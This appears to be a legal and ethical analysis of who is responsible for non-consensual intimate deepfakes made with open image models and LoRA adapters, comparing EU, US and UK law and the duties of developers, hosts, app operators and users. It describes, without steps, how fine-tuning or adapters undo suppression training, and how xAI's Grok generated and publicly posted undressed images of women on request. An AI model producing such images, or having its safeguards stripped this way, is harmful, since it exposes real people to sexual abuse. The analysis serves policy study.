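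### Weights, adapters, web demos and home use

Article 5 of the AI Act refers only to AI systems, and a file of weights is probably not one. The Act's original recitals state that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. Article 2 makes the same distinction, listing providers of AI systems separately from providers of general-purpose models, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

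A developer that publishes weights together with a program to run them has a much weaker defence, because the two make a working system. This distinction is odd, since a user can download the two separately and combine them in minutes. An open-source licence wouldn't help such a developer either, because the Act generally exempts open-source systems, but not from Article 5.

The argument that the law covers bare weights rests on the new recitals. They mention data cleaning and refusal training, which model developers do, and their reference to open-source releases suggests that lawmakers had considered downloads. But people also release complete systems as open source, so the recitals don't establish that weights alone are covered.

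The text fits adapters even less well than base models, because a LoRA file can't generate anything until somebody adds it to a base model. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a commentary published on a Swedish internet-freedom site, Alexandersson (2026) considers it uncertain whether the ban covers the distribution of weights. That is hard to reconcile with Alexandersson's statement that someone who makes a LoRA for undressing people is the provider of a forbidden AI system and can't legally share it in the EU.

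The LoRA's purpose is obvious in that example, and a court might decide that its maker had supplied the last missing part of a forbidden system. That would suit the ban's aim but stretch its wording. The AI Act also defines placing a system on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the customer pays. Someone who sells adapters would meet this condition more easily than someone who uploads a file for free.

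A further difficulty is that a user could make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) by loading two adapters, neither of which is intended for that purpose. One is a general-purpose adapter for sexual images, which its maker may intend for pictures of invented adults. The other is a face-identity adapter, which has no sexual content of its own.

A web demo, such as a Hugging Face Space, is much easier to classify. It combines a model with an interface and the code that runs it, so it is an AI system in any ordinary sense. AI Forensics' test suggests that many Spaces would repeatedly undress people in images on request. The builder of a Space that does this and has no safeguards meets the main conditions of the ban, although a hobbyist could again argue that the project wasn't commercial.

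Hugging Face supplies the machines for other people's Spaces, but it is usually not their provider under the AI Act because it has not developed them or offered them under its own name. Its responsibility for them therefore depends mainly on the EU's law for hosts.

The ban may not cover home users. Article 5 of the AI Act restricts use only by deployers, and Article 3 defines that term to exclude anyone who uses a system "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". The 2026 regulation didn't change that definition. However, the Commission's announcement says that the banned systems may not be "used in the EU", and Alexandersson concludes that generating a nude picture of someone without consent on a home computer is a direct breach.

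An enforcer could reply that making sexual images of another person is not purely personal, especially if the user means to harass the victim or share the result. Someone who takes paid requests is acting professionally and has no such defence. For everyone else, national criminal law is a more reliable basis, and Alexandersson agrees that authorities will usually use it. In Sweden, the possible offences include unlawful breach of privacy and defamation.

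EU countries must also criminalize non-consensual sexual deepfakes by 2027, according to Digital Watch's *New Spanish bill targets AI misuse of images and voices*. The 2024 directive behind this requires them to punish people who produce such material and then make it available to the public. A user who makes an image but never shares it could therefore escape punishment, unless national law goes further.

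### When modifying a model makes someone its provider

A separate part of the AI Act regulates general-purpose models. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally classify a model as general-purpose if it can generate text, audio, images or video and took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations to train. Someone who modifies such a model can become its provider, particularly if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

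Adapters come nowhere near this. Gandikota and colleagues put the training of Stable Diffusion 2.0 at about 150,000 GPU-hours, so a third would be 50,000. When Creţu and colleagues brought back a filtered concept by fine-tuning, they needed less than an hour on one graphics card. Assuming comparable cards, a one-hour run uses

$$\frac{1}{150{,}000} \approx 0.0007\%$$

of the original compute. The maker of an adapter would have to keep that card running for nearly six years to reach the threshold.

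Stable Diffusion 2.0 may not count as a general-purpose model. If its developers ran A100 processors at a third of their top speed of about $3.1 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, 150,000 processor-hours of training came to about $5.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, just over half the guideline figure.

The one-third rule makes sense for its main purpose, deciding who has to document a model. Someone who has redone a third of the training knows things about the model that its original developer does not. But compute is a poor measure of the risk of misuse, because a change that takes almost no compute can restore what a developer spent months suppressing.

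Crossing the threshold wouldn't add much protection against NCII. Providers of general-purpose models must keep documentation, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers who release a model under an open-source licence without making money from it may be exempt from some of these duties. Providers must also assess and reduce risks if their model has "systemic risk", a category that starts at about $10^{25}$ operations, a hundred times the ordinary threshold.

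None of this exempts adapter makers from Article 5, which depends on who provides an AI system. The one-third rule determines who provides a general-purpose model. Someone who does far too little training to meet that rule could still break the ban by putting an adapter into a nudifier app.

### Hosts under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, doesn't oblige hosts to check everything their users upload. A host generally isn't liable for illegal content until it knows about it, and then has to remove it promptly. Every host must also give people a way to report such content.

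"Illegal content" can mean any information that breaks EU or national law, either in itself or through a connected activity, so a LoRA file could qualify. But a report gives the host the necessary knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". This should be easy for a sexual deepfake reported with the victim's complaint, but a host could argue that an adapter needs closer examination because lawyers disagree about whether the file is an AI system.

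The easiest files to report are those whose descriptions say they are for undressing real people, like some that Transformer found on Hugging Face. Someone reporting a file called "Test model" would need more evidence, such as proof that it matches a deleted celebrity adapter. Even then, a celebrity's likeness alone doesn't make the adapter illegal under Article 5.

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) criticises the EU's rules for acting only after the harm and relying on victims to find and report the images. The Digital Services Act sets no fixed deadline for removal. Its strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms, but most of the harm occurs on small sites, often outside the EU.

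Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, who were depicted in sexual deepfakes or associated with them. "Associated" is broad here. Only eight members had live manipulated images, while 22 appeared on what the researchers call gateway sites, which put a link to a nudifier next to a politician's biography or portrait. Such a page may contain no AI system and no sexual picture, so neither the AI Act nor an ordinary removal request deals with it well.

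Their policy brief came out in October 2026, three months after the EU published the ban. It still recommended extending the rules to gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models, so they evidently did not think the ban already covered them.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

The main federal law in the United States is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to knowingly publish NCII, including realistic computer-made images, or threaten to publish it. Since May 2026, websites and apps that mainly carry users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

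The law covers images, so it helps a victim whose picture appears in a hosting site's gallery, but not one who finds only an adapter of herself there. The host could comply by deleting the sample pictures within 48 hours and leaving up the adapter that made them. Suing the host over the adapter is harder because of Section 230, an older law that generally protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post.

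Publication also matters for users. Someone who makes a sexual image of an adult and keeps it private does not commit the TAKE IT DOWN Act's offence, although state law may apply. For CSAM, federal law covers making and possession as well as publication.

Arkansas's Act 827 comes closer to the EU's approach because a provider's legal position depends on whether it has reasonable safeguards. The EU ban leaves open whether a safeguard is reasonable if anyone who downloads the model can remove it, and the same question arises for open-weight models under the Arkansas law.

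The United Kingdom has gone furthest in targeting the tools themselves. The Crime and Policing Bill, as the government introduced it in 2025, included an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator made to produce CSAM. The definition covered electronic information as well as programs, which avoids the EU's problem with the term "AI system", because a LoRA file is electronic information. The offence covers only tools made or adapted for that purpose, so it doesn't apply to a general image model merely because a criminal could misuse it.

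The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence in England and Wales to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The offence applies even if the image is never published, so it covers people who use a model at home as well as those who post requests on a forum.

The UK has also passed laws on nudification tools, according to Digital Watch's *UK regulator updates online safety guidance on AI-generated intimate imagery*. Shultz and colleagues report that the UK, like the United States, now requires platforms to remove AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery within 48 hours.

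Ofcom, the online safety regulator, also wants certain platforms to look for known images by comparing hashes. It recommends StopNCII, a database of hashes of intimate images. Ofcom expected its new codes to take effect in autumn 2026 if Parliament approved them. Hash matching should help with reposted pictures, but a user with an adapter can make a new picture that isn't in any database.

### One adapter and four parties

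Suppose a developer trains a model to avoid nudity and publishes it with open weights. The model passes independent tests that use ordinary prompts and photographs. Someone with an anonymous account then uploads a free LoRA file that restores its ability to generate nudity, and describes the file as a tool for undressing people in photographs. A hosting site lists it. A man downloads the file, makes a nude picture of an adult colleague on his own computer and shows it to nobody.

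The table shows who would probably be answerable under the laws above.

| Party | European Union | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Probably not, if loading the LoRA is a significant modification | Not under the TAKE IT DOWN Act; Arkansas law considers the safeguards | Probably not, because it didn't make the model for this purpose |
| Adapter maker | Possibly, if the file counts as an AI system and the maker acts commercially | Not under the TAKE IT DOWN Act | Probably, under the laws on nudification tools |
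| Host | Possibly, if it keeps the file after a clear report and the file is illegal | Has to remove images on request, but not the adapter | Has to remove images; liability for the file depends on the laws on tools |
| User | Doubtful under the AI Act; depends on national law | Not under the TAKE IT DOWN Act unless he publishes or threatens to | Yes, in England and Wales |

In the United States, nobody in this example is liable under the TAKE IT DOWN Act until the man posts the picture. He then commits a crime, and the site where he posted it must remove it within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't require anyone to remove the adapter, so other people can still use it.

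In the EU, who is responsible depends on how courts interpret terms such as "significant modification" and "AI system". If loading a LoRA is not a significant modification, the developer has to show that its safeguards were adequate even though a free file defeated them. If a LoRA counts as an AI system, its maker may be a provider, and the host has a stronger reason to remove the LoRA after a report. If courts decide that loading a LoRA is a significant modification and that a LoRA is not an AI system, only the user is left to hold responsible, and the AI Act may not apply to that user.

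Splitting the tool into harmless-looking parts makes responsibility harder to assign. Suppose the man had instead used one LoRA to draw invented nude adults and a general face adapter to reproduce his colleague's face. Neither maker would have intended NCII, and each could blame the other's file for making it possible. Both would probably escape liability under the EU's purpose test. The UK's offence of making the image would still apply to the man, because it doesn't depend on which files he used.

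Even where the law is clear, someone has to identify the person responsible. The host may have the uploader's email address and connection records, but a careful uploader can make both useless. The colleague shown in the picture won't complain, because she doesn't know it exists.

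## The argument over who should bear responsibility

Most of the people behind a harmful picture may not be legally liable for it. Whether they should bear responsibility is a separate question, which depends on how much each of them knew and could have done.

### What a developer could foresee

Kamachee and colleagues make the main case against developers. They argue that if a developer trains a photorealistic video model without effectively filtering out explicit material, adds no adequate safeguards after training, and then publishes the weights, it foreseeably contributes to harm it could have reduced. They don't claim that publishing weights is wrong in itself, or that developers must prevent all misuse.

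When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, it could say that nobody had published such a capable generator before. A company releasing a video model in 2025 did not have that excuse. It could look up what people had done with Stable Diffusion, including how quickly they disabled the safety checker and trained the model on particular faces. The company could therefore have known what kind of harm to expect, even if it couldn't have known who the victims would be.

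Developers can reply, correctly, that they don't control what others do to a model after release. Creţu and colleagues needed less than an hour of fine-tuning to undo a data filter. But people attach LoRA files to nearly every popular model, so developers can expect this and test for it. None of the ten video developers that Kamachee and colleagues examined reported doing so.

The reply works better for a careful developer. If a company filters its data, suppresses nudity and tests the result under fine-tuning, it has not made the three choices that Kamachee and colleagues object to, even if somebody still trains an adapter that defeats all these measures. Their argument applies to careless releases and does not establish what a careful developer owes when its safeguards fail.

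### The models that are already out

A second reply is that harmful models already circulate. If anyone can download Wan 2.x, a new developer that filters its data loses users and protects nobody. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it, mainly because many offenders are teenagers with few skills who will give up if the task becomes harder. Safeguards also prevent accidental explicit output and make it easier for the law to single out deliberate circumvention.

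They add that early choices have lasting effects. LAION released its picture collection in March 2022, researchers found CSAM in it in December 2023, and LAION published a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had trained many models on the original, and people still use some of them. A careless release in 2026 could stay in use for a similarly long time.

They cite research on online piracy as evidence that small obstacles change behaviour. A 2023 study by Smith found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent. Earlier work by Danaher found that ranking piracy sites lower moved people towards legal sources, although in both cases people who kept looking could still find the pirated films online.

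The comparison with film piracy supports the general point that people are lazy, but a rise in legal sales doesn't show how far piracy fell. If a film sold 1,000 legal copies and people pirated 5,000, an extra 140 sales would replace at most 2.8 per cent of the pirated copies. People who can't find a pirated film can also buy it legally, while people who want a sexual picture of a classmate have no lawful substitute. Some of them would lose interest, and others might look harder.

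The third weakness is that the piracy studies support action by services that list adapters and nudifier apps more than action by model developers. The studies measured what happened when search engines made existing files harder to find, which is good evidence for delisting but much weaker evidence for filtering a model's training data. Filtering mainly hinders the first person who has to train an adapter, and it doesn't hinder anyone else once a hosting site lists the file.

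### Hosts: neutral infrastructure or gatekeepers

In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on posts from 4chan's politics board and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The company's chief executive first suggested keeping the model online with warnings but without the demo. Staff couldn't think of a licence or gate that would restrict it to research, and they eventually blocked the model. One anonymous user objected that "a model is a tool".

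Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale tell this story in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*. The user's objection is the core of the case for neutrality. A host can't know what people will do with a general tool, and most of them will do nothing wrong. The host may also remove the wrong things. In 2020 GitHub, a site for sharing code, took down a program for downloading YouTube videos after a complaint from the American record industry, then restored it on legal advice. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that apparently generated singing in Xi Jinping's voice. The company relied on a clause in the underlying software's licence that banned political uses, and it is unclear whether the complaint involved official pressure. A company that gets used to removing models will receive more such requests.

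The argument against treating hosts as neutral is that they already make choices that promote particular models. When the artist SamDoesArts complained that someone had made a model of his style, Civitai emailed him to say that his complaint had inspired many more such models and that the site was holding a contest to find the best one. Hosts also rank models and show sample pictures, and Hugging Face Spaces runs models on its own machines. Gorwa and Veale add that a model can do more damage than a single harmful post, because people can use it to make any number of new pictures.

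They describe three tests a host could apply, which resemble the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability:

- **Intended use.** The host judges a model by its name, description and stated purpose. An adapter whose page says it undresses people fails at once.
- **Actual misuse.** The host acts once it learns that people are misusing a model, whatever the maker intended. An adapter of an actress in ordinary clothes could fail if someone shows that people mostly use it for sexual pictures.
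- **Likely use.** The host judges what a model could do and how much harm would follow. A general image editor might fail even if its maker had no bad intentions and nobody had complained.

The first test takes little work, but the other two require expertise and staff. Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees in 2023. Gorwa and Veale therefore don't expect hosts to examine every model for every harm. They propose "evidence packs", standard forms listing what a complainant should supply to show that a model can cause a particular harm or that people are misusing it elsewhere. For a renamed celebrity adapter, a matching hash might be enough evidence.

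They also doubt some of the measures that hosts prefer to removal. Asking people for contact details that nobody verifies may be "friction theatre". Hosts that moderate more strictly may lose users to hosts that can't moderate at all. One peer-to-peer marketplace, launched in 2023, was designed to make removal impossible.

Neutrality is least convincing where a model fails the first test, as did the adapters for making nude pictures of politicians that Transformer found on Hugging Face in 2026. The company knew about the problem, since Transformer had raised it a year earlier and Hugging Face executives had condemned sexual deepfakes in *Teen Vogue* in 2024. It could also afford to run a text search, as its chief executive had just announced annualised revenue of more than \$100 million.

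A keyword search can find models that may be harmful, but someone still has to judge them. In May 2026 Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for terms often associated with NCII and CSAM and found more than 29,000 models. One of the terms was "realistic", which would also match models unrelated to either kind of material.

### The people nearest the harm

Users who make NCII are the only people in the chain who choose a victim. They know whether that person consented, and they could prevent the harm by not making the images. American legislators have mostly targeted these users. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) read 63 state laws on sexual deepfakes and found that only five explicitly target companies or others who supply the technology.

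Blaming users is fair, but it prevents little if they don't expect to be caught. People who generate images at home leave few traces, and most forum commenters are anonymous. Many other users are children. Ding and colleagues cite a count of about 600 affected students worldwide. A 14-year-old who uses an app to make a fake nude of a classmate has done something seriously wrong, but an adult built the app, and most legal systems hold children less responsible than adults.

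Makers of adapters for named people are easier to blame than developers or hosts, because they choose the subject and collect the photographs. They are also fewer than the users, and one account had uploaded hundreds of celebrity adapters on Civitai. Banning or prosecuting such prolific makers might reduce the supply noticeably, but investigating the many people who each shared only one file would cost a lot and remove few adapters.

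A general adapter is harder to judge, because its maker may have meant it only for invented characters. But the maker, like the developer of a base model, still knows that some people will misuse it.

### What suppliers of parts would owe

Under American product liability law, a company that supplies a sound part is usually not liable when someone builds it into a dangerous product, unless the supplier played a substantial role in designing that product. Arcila (2025), in *AI Liability Along the Value Chain*, draws on these rules to decide when contributors to an AI system should be liable. The factors are each contributor's expertise, the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient, the context in which the system runs, whether a supplier should have foreseen the specific use, and how far each contributor took part in causing the harm.

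Suppose a nudifier app combines a public base model, a LoRA for explicit images and a general face adapter. The app's builder chose the parts, runs the service and knows its purpose, so nearly every factor favors holding the builder responsible. The base-model developer has more expertise and could have filtered the training data once for everybody, but took no part in building the app. The LoRA's maker foresaw explicit pictures and the face adapter's maker foresaw pictures of real people, but perhaps neither foresaw explicit pictures of real people. A rule that considered only intentions might hold neither of them responsible. Under Arcila's factors, a court could also ask whether they should have expected people to combine the two files, since it is now common knowledge that people do this.

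A supplier can also participate by providing computing power. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* describes a case against the chatbot company Character.AI in which a US court let claims against Google proceed, partly on the theory that Google had supplied a component. Google had provided specialised computing that went beyond ordinary business services. The court did not decide whether Google was liable, but by the same reasoning, a host that runs an image editor on its own graphics processors is more exposed to liability than one that only stores files.

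Cases about component parts usually involve accidents, while NCII involves deliberate wrongdoing. Courts often find that a deliberate crime breaks the causal link between a supplier's carelessness and the injury. They are less willing to do so when the supplier was careless precisely because it ignored the risk of that crime. The foreseeability argument therefore matters legally as well as ethically.

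According to MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, EU liability for a defective product can extend to the company behind an AI model inside it, unless the model is free, open-source software developed and supplied outside a commercial activity. That exception would probably cover a hobbyist's adapter, but a company that gives away weights to attract paying customers would have more trouble relying on it.

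People also disagree over whether liability should be strict, meaning a developer pays for harm however careful it was, or fault-based, meaning it pays only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports the same dispute over AI agents and notes that open models make it harder to divide responsibility. Strict liability would give developers the strongest incentive to find safeguards that last, but it could stop universities and small companies from publishing models at all, since they cannot recall copies or insure against everything strangers do with them.

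In a report published by Mozilla (2025), Arcila favours fault as the starting point for liability, with responsibility shared along the chain and stricter rules for some cases. Arcila would also make fault easier to prove by giving claimants better access to evidence or shifting the burden of proof. This would matter a great deal to victims of nudifier apps. According to Ding and colleagues, the apps generally don't disclose which model they use, so a victim may not know which developer to sue.

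### The case for open models

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that critics should measure marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond that of closed models or older technology. It examines seven kinds of misuse, including NCII, and finds that past studies had not clearly assessed this added risk in most cases. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of the method: specify the threat, assess the existing risk, assess the existing defences, show what risk the open model adds, assess how hard the added risk is to defend against, and state the uncertainties.

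For non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), the threat might be a teenager with one photograph of a classmate. Some risk existed before 2022, since face-swapping programs and photo editors were already available and an undressing app had more than 95,000 users in 2019. The main defences were the skill needed to make a convincing fake and the removal of pictures after they were posted. Open generators reduced the skill needed and made removal more work. How much they increased the risk is uncertain, because researchers have counted downloads, search results and reports instead of victims.

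The result also depends on what the new model is compared with. Let $R(S)$ be the harm people do when a set of models $S$ is available. The risk that a new model $m$ adds is

$$\Delta_m = R(S \cup \{m\}) - R(S)$$

Suppose ten equally good models are available, and any one of them would be enough for people to make 1,000 harmful pictures. Each developer could truthfully say that its own release made no difference, because the other nine models would have been enough. But if none of the ten had been released, the pictures would not have been made. The argument that harmful models are already out relies on looking at one release at a time, while regulators deciding on a rule for all developers should consider the combined effect of all the releases. Real models also differ in quality, so a new one that preserves faces better would add some harm even if others were already available.

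Kapoor and colleagues also describe the benefits of open models. The developer of a closed model alone decides what users may make, so a painter cannot appeal if it refuses to generate figure studies. With open weights, the painter can change the model. People can also keep private pictures on their own machines, and smaller companies depend less on a few large ones. Open weights help researchers too. Lu and colleagues could show that erased concepts survive in Stable Diffusion 1.4 because they could edit the model and watch every denoising step. Kapoor and colleagues admit that weights alone are not always enough, for example when researchers need the training data to trace a bias.

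Kamachee and colleagues accept most of this, and also that explicit generators have lawful uses among consenting adults. A model needs nearly the same abilities to make an explicit picture of an invented adult as to make NCII, so a filter that obstructs one obstructs the other. One compromise is to keep explicit material out of the base model and let adults train adapters on pictures of people who have consented. This burdens people who have done nothing wrong. It also protects less than it seems to, because anyone who obtains such an adapter can combine it with a stranger's face.

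Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that developers can decide separately how open to make each component of a model. A developer could publish its code and a description of its data but keep the weights private, or publish the weights only after filtering and suppression. This view is compatible with demands like that of Kamachee and colleagues, which would restrict how developers release weights without forbidding their release.

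### Grok and the safety of closed models

Keeping capable generators on company servers is not enough to prevent misuse. Grok's weights were on xAI's servers, and xAI could see every request. Yet in late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and it posted the results as public replies.

Grok made about a third as many sexualised images in its busiest recorded hour, on 8 January 2026, as Cui and colleagues found in 41 days on part of 4chan. The counts are not directly comparable, because the hour was a peak and many of the Grok requests were for bikinis. But a closed model built into a large social network produced abuse on a scale that hobbyists with adapters would struggle to match.

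On 9 January X limited the chatbot's image generation to paying subscribers. Ding and colleagues describe how journalists soon found that people could still use the same model for free through Grok's website and app.

OpenAI's DALL-E 2 was also closed, but there is no known case of people using it for NCII at scale. The two companies had similar control over their models but used it very differently. The operator of a closed model can prevent misuse and has the records to notice it, and outsiders can pressure that operator to act. NBC News reported in April 2026 that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over the deepfakes, and nobody can make an equivalent threat about a model on thousands of home computers.

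xAI therefore had less excuse than the developer of an open model. It could have known about the misuse within hours and stopped it the same day. Grok also weakens one argument against open models, because an open model adds less risk while a popular closed service offers the same thing. That is a reason to hold both to a higher standard, and a poor reason to relax about either.

### Responsibility across the ecosystem

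An earlier paper, *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025), described how open-source face-swapping models and nearly 200 nudifying programs let people without technical skills make NCII in minutes. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian later expanded this account to cover 11 kinds of technology. Datasets, models and interfaces help people create the images, and social networks and other sites distribute them. Search engines, advertising platforms, app stores and deepfake communities help people find the tools. Developer platforms such as Hugging Face and cloud providers supply the infrastructure, and payment processors handle the money.

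The argument about weights leaves out large companies whose services support or distribute nudifying tools. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudifier websites, which found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them and that 53 used Google's sign-in. Another investigation found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in images or show them in minimal clothing. These companies may never have handled a model, but they could withdraw their services once someone told them about the misuse. In May 2025, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, which had more than 650,000 users, closed after a service provider dropped it.

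The map shows that 11 kinds of technology contribute but not how much each one does, which is a weakness in a theory of responsibility. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have barely studied the connections. For example, nobody has established whether Civitai's ban on content depicting real people reduced the number of nudifier apps. Until someone measures such effects, a company can point to another part of the map that might matter more.

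Pressure on infrastructure providers can also harm people who make lawful content. A payment company has little reason to distinguish NCII from lawful adult content if refusing both is cheaper. As a private business, it decides without a hearing, and a small artist or sex worker who loses an account may have no practical way to challenge the decision.

### What each could have known, prevented and afforded

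| Who | Could have known | Could have prevented | Could have afforded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | The likely kinds of misuse, but not the victims | Easy misuse of the unmodified model | Filtering and suppression; staged release is harder for small teams |
| Maker of an adapter for a real person | Whose likeness it copies and whether they agreed | That file, until others copy it | Not making it costs nothing |
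| Maker of a general adapter | That some people will misuse it | Little, once the file is public | Withholding it also costs lawful users |
| Host | What file names, hashes and complaints reveal | Easy discovery, and use on its own machines | Text and hash searches; testing every model is expensive |
| Operator of an app or closed service | Every request on its servers | Most misuse of its own service | Filters, as a cost of doing business |
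| Payment, cloud or app-store company | Who its customers are, once someone reports them | An abusive business's income or reach | Refusing service, at some risk to lawful customers |
| User | Whether the person consented | The picture itself | Not making it costs nothing |

Users and makers of purpose-built tools deserve the most blame, because they know the most and would lose nothing by stopping. Their blame does not reduce anyone else's, so a host that ignores a clear report is no less at fault because the user is worse. The people most to blame may also be the hardest to influence, which is a practical reason to place duties on companies that can be located and have money to comply.

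How much a company should have to spend is a familiar question in negligence law. A well-known American test, from a 1947 opinion by the judge Learned Hand, compares the cost of a precaution, $B$, with the probability of harm, $P$, times the size of the loss, $L$. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

$$B < PL$$

The test is hard to apply when one company's safeguard depends on another's. Suppose suppression training costs a developer \$20,000, moderation costs a host \$20,000, and each case of NCII does \$10,000 of harm, insofar as that harm can be priced. If only the developer acts, an adapter on the hosting site undoes the safeguard for nearly everyone, and the training prevents one case. If only the host acts, people use the unprotected base model, and moderation also prevents one case. If both act, they prevent ten cases.

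The developer's safeguards and the host's moderation would each cost \$20,000 and save only \$10,000 without the other. Together they would cost \$40,000 and save \$100,000. If neither acted, each could pass Learned Hand's test by pointing to the other's inaction, and nine cases that they could have prevented only by acting together would go ahead.
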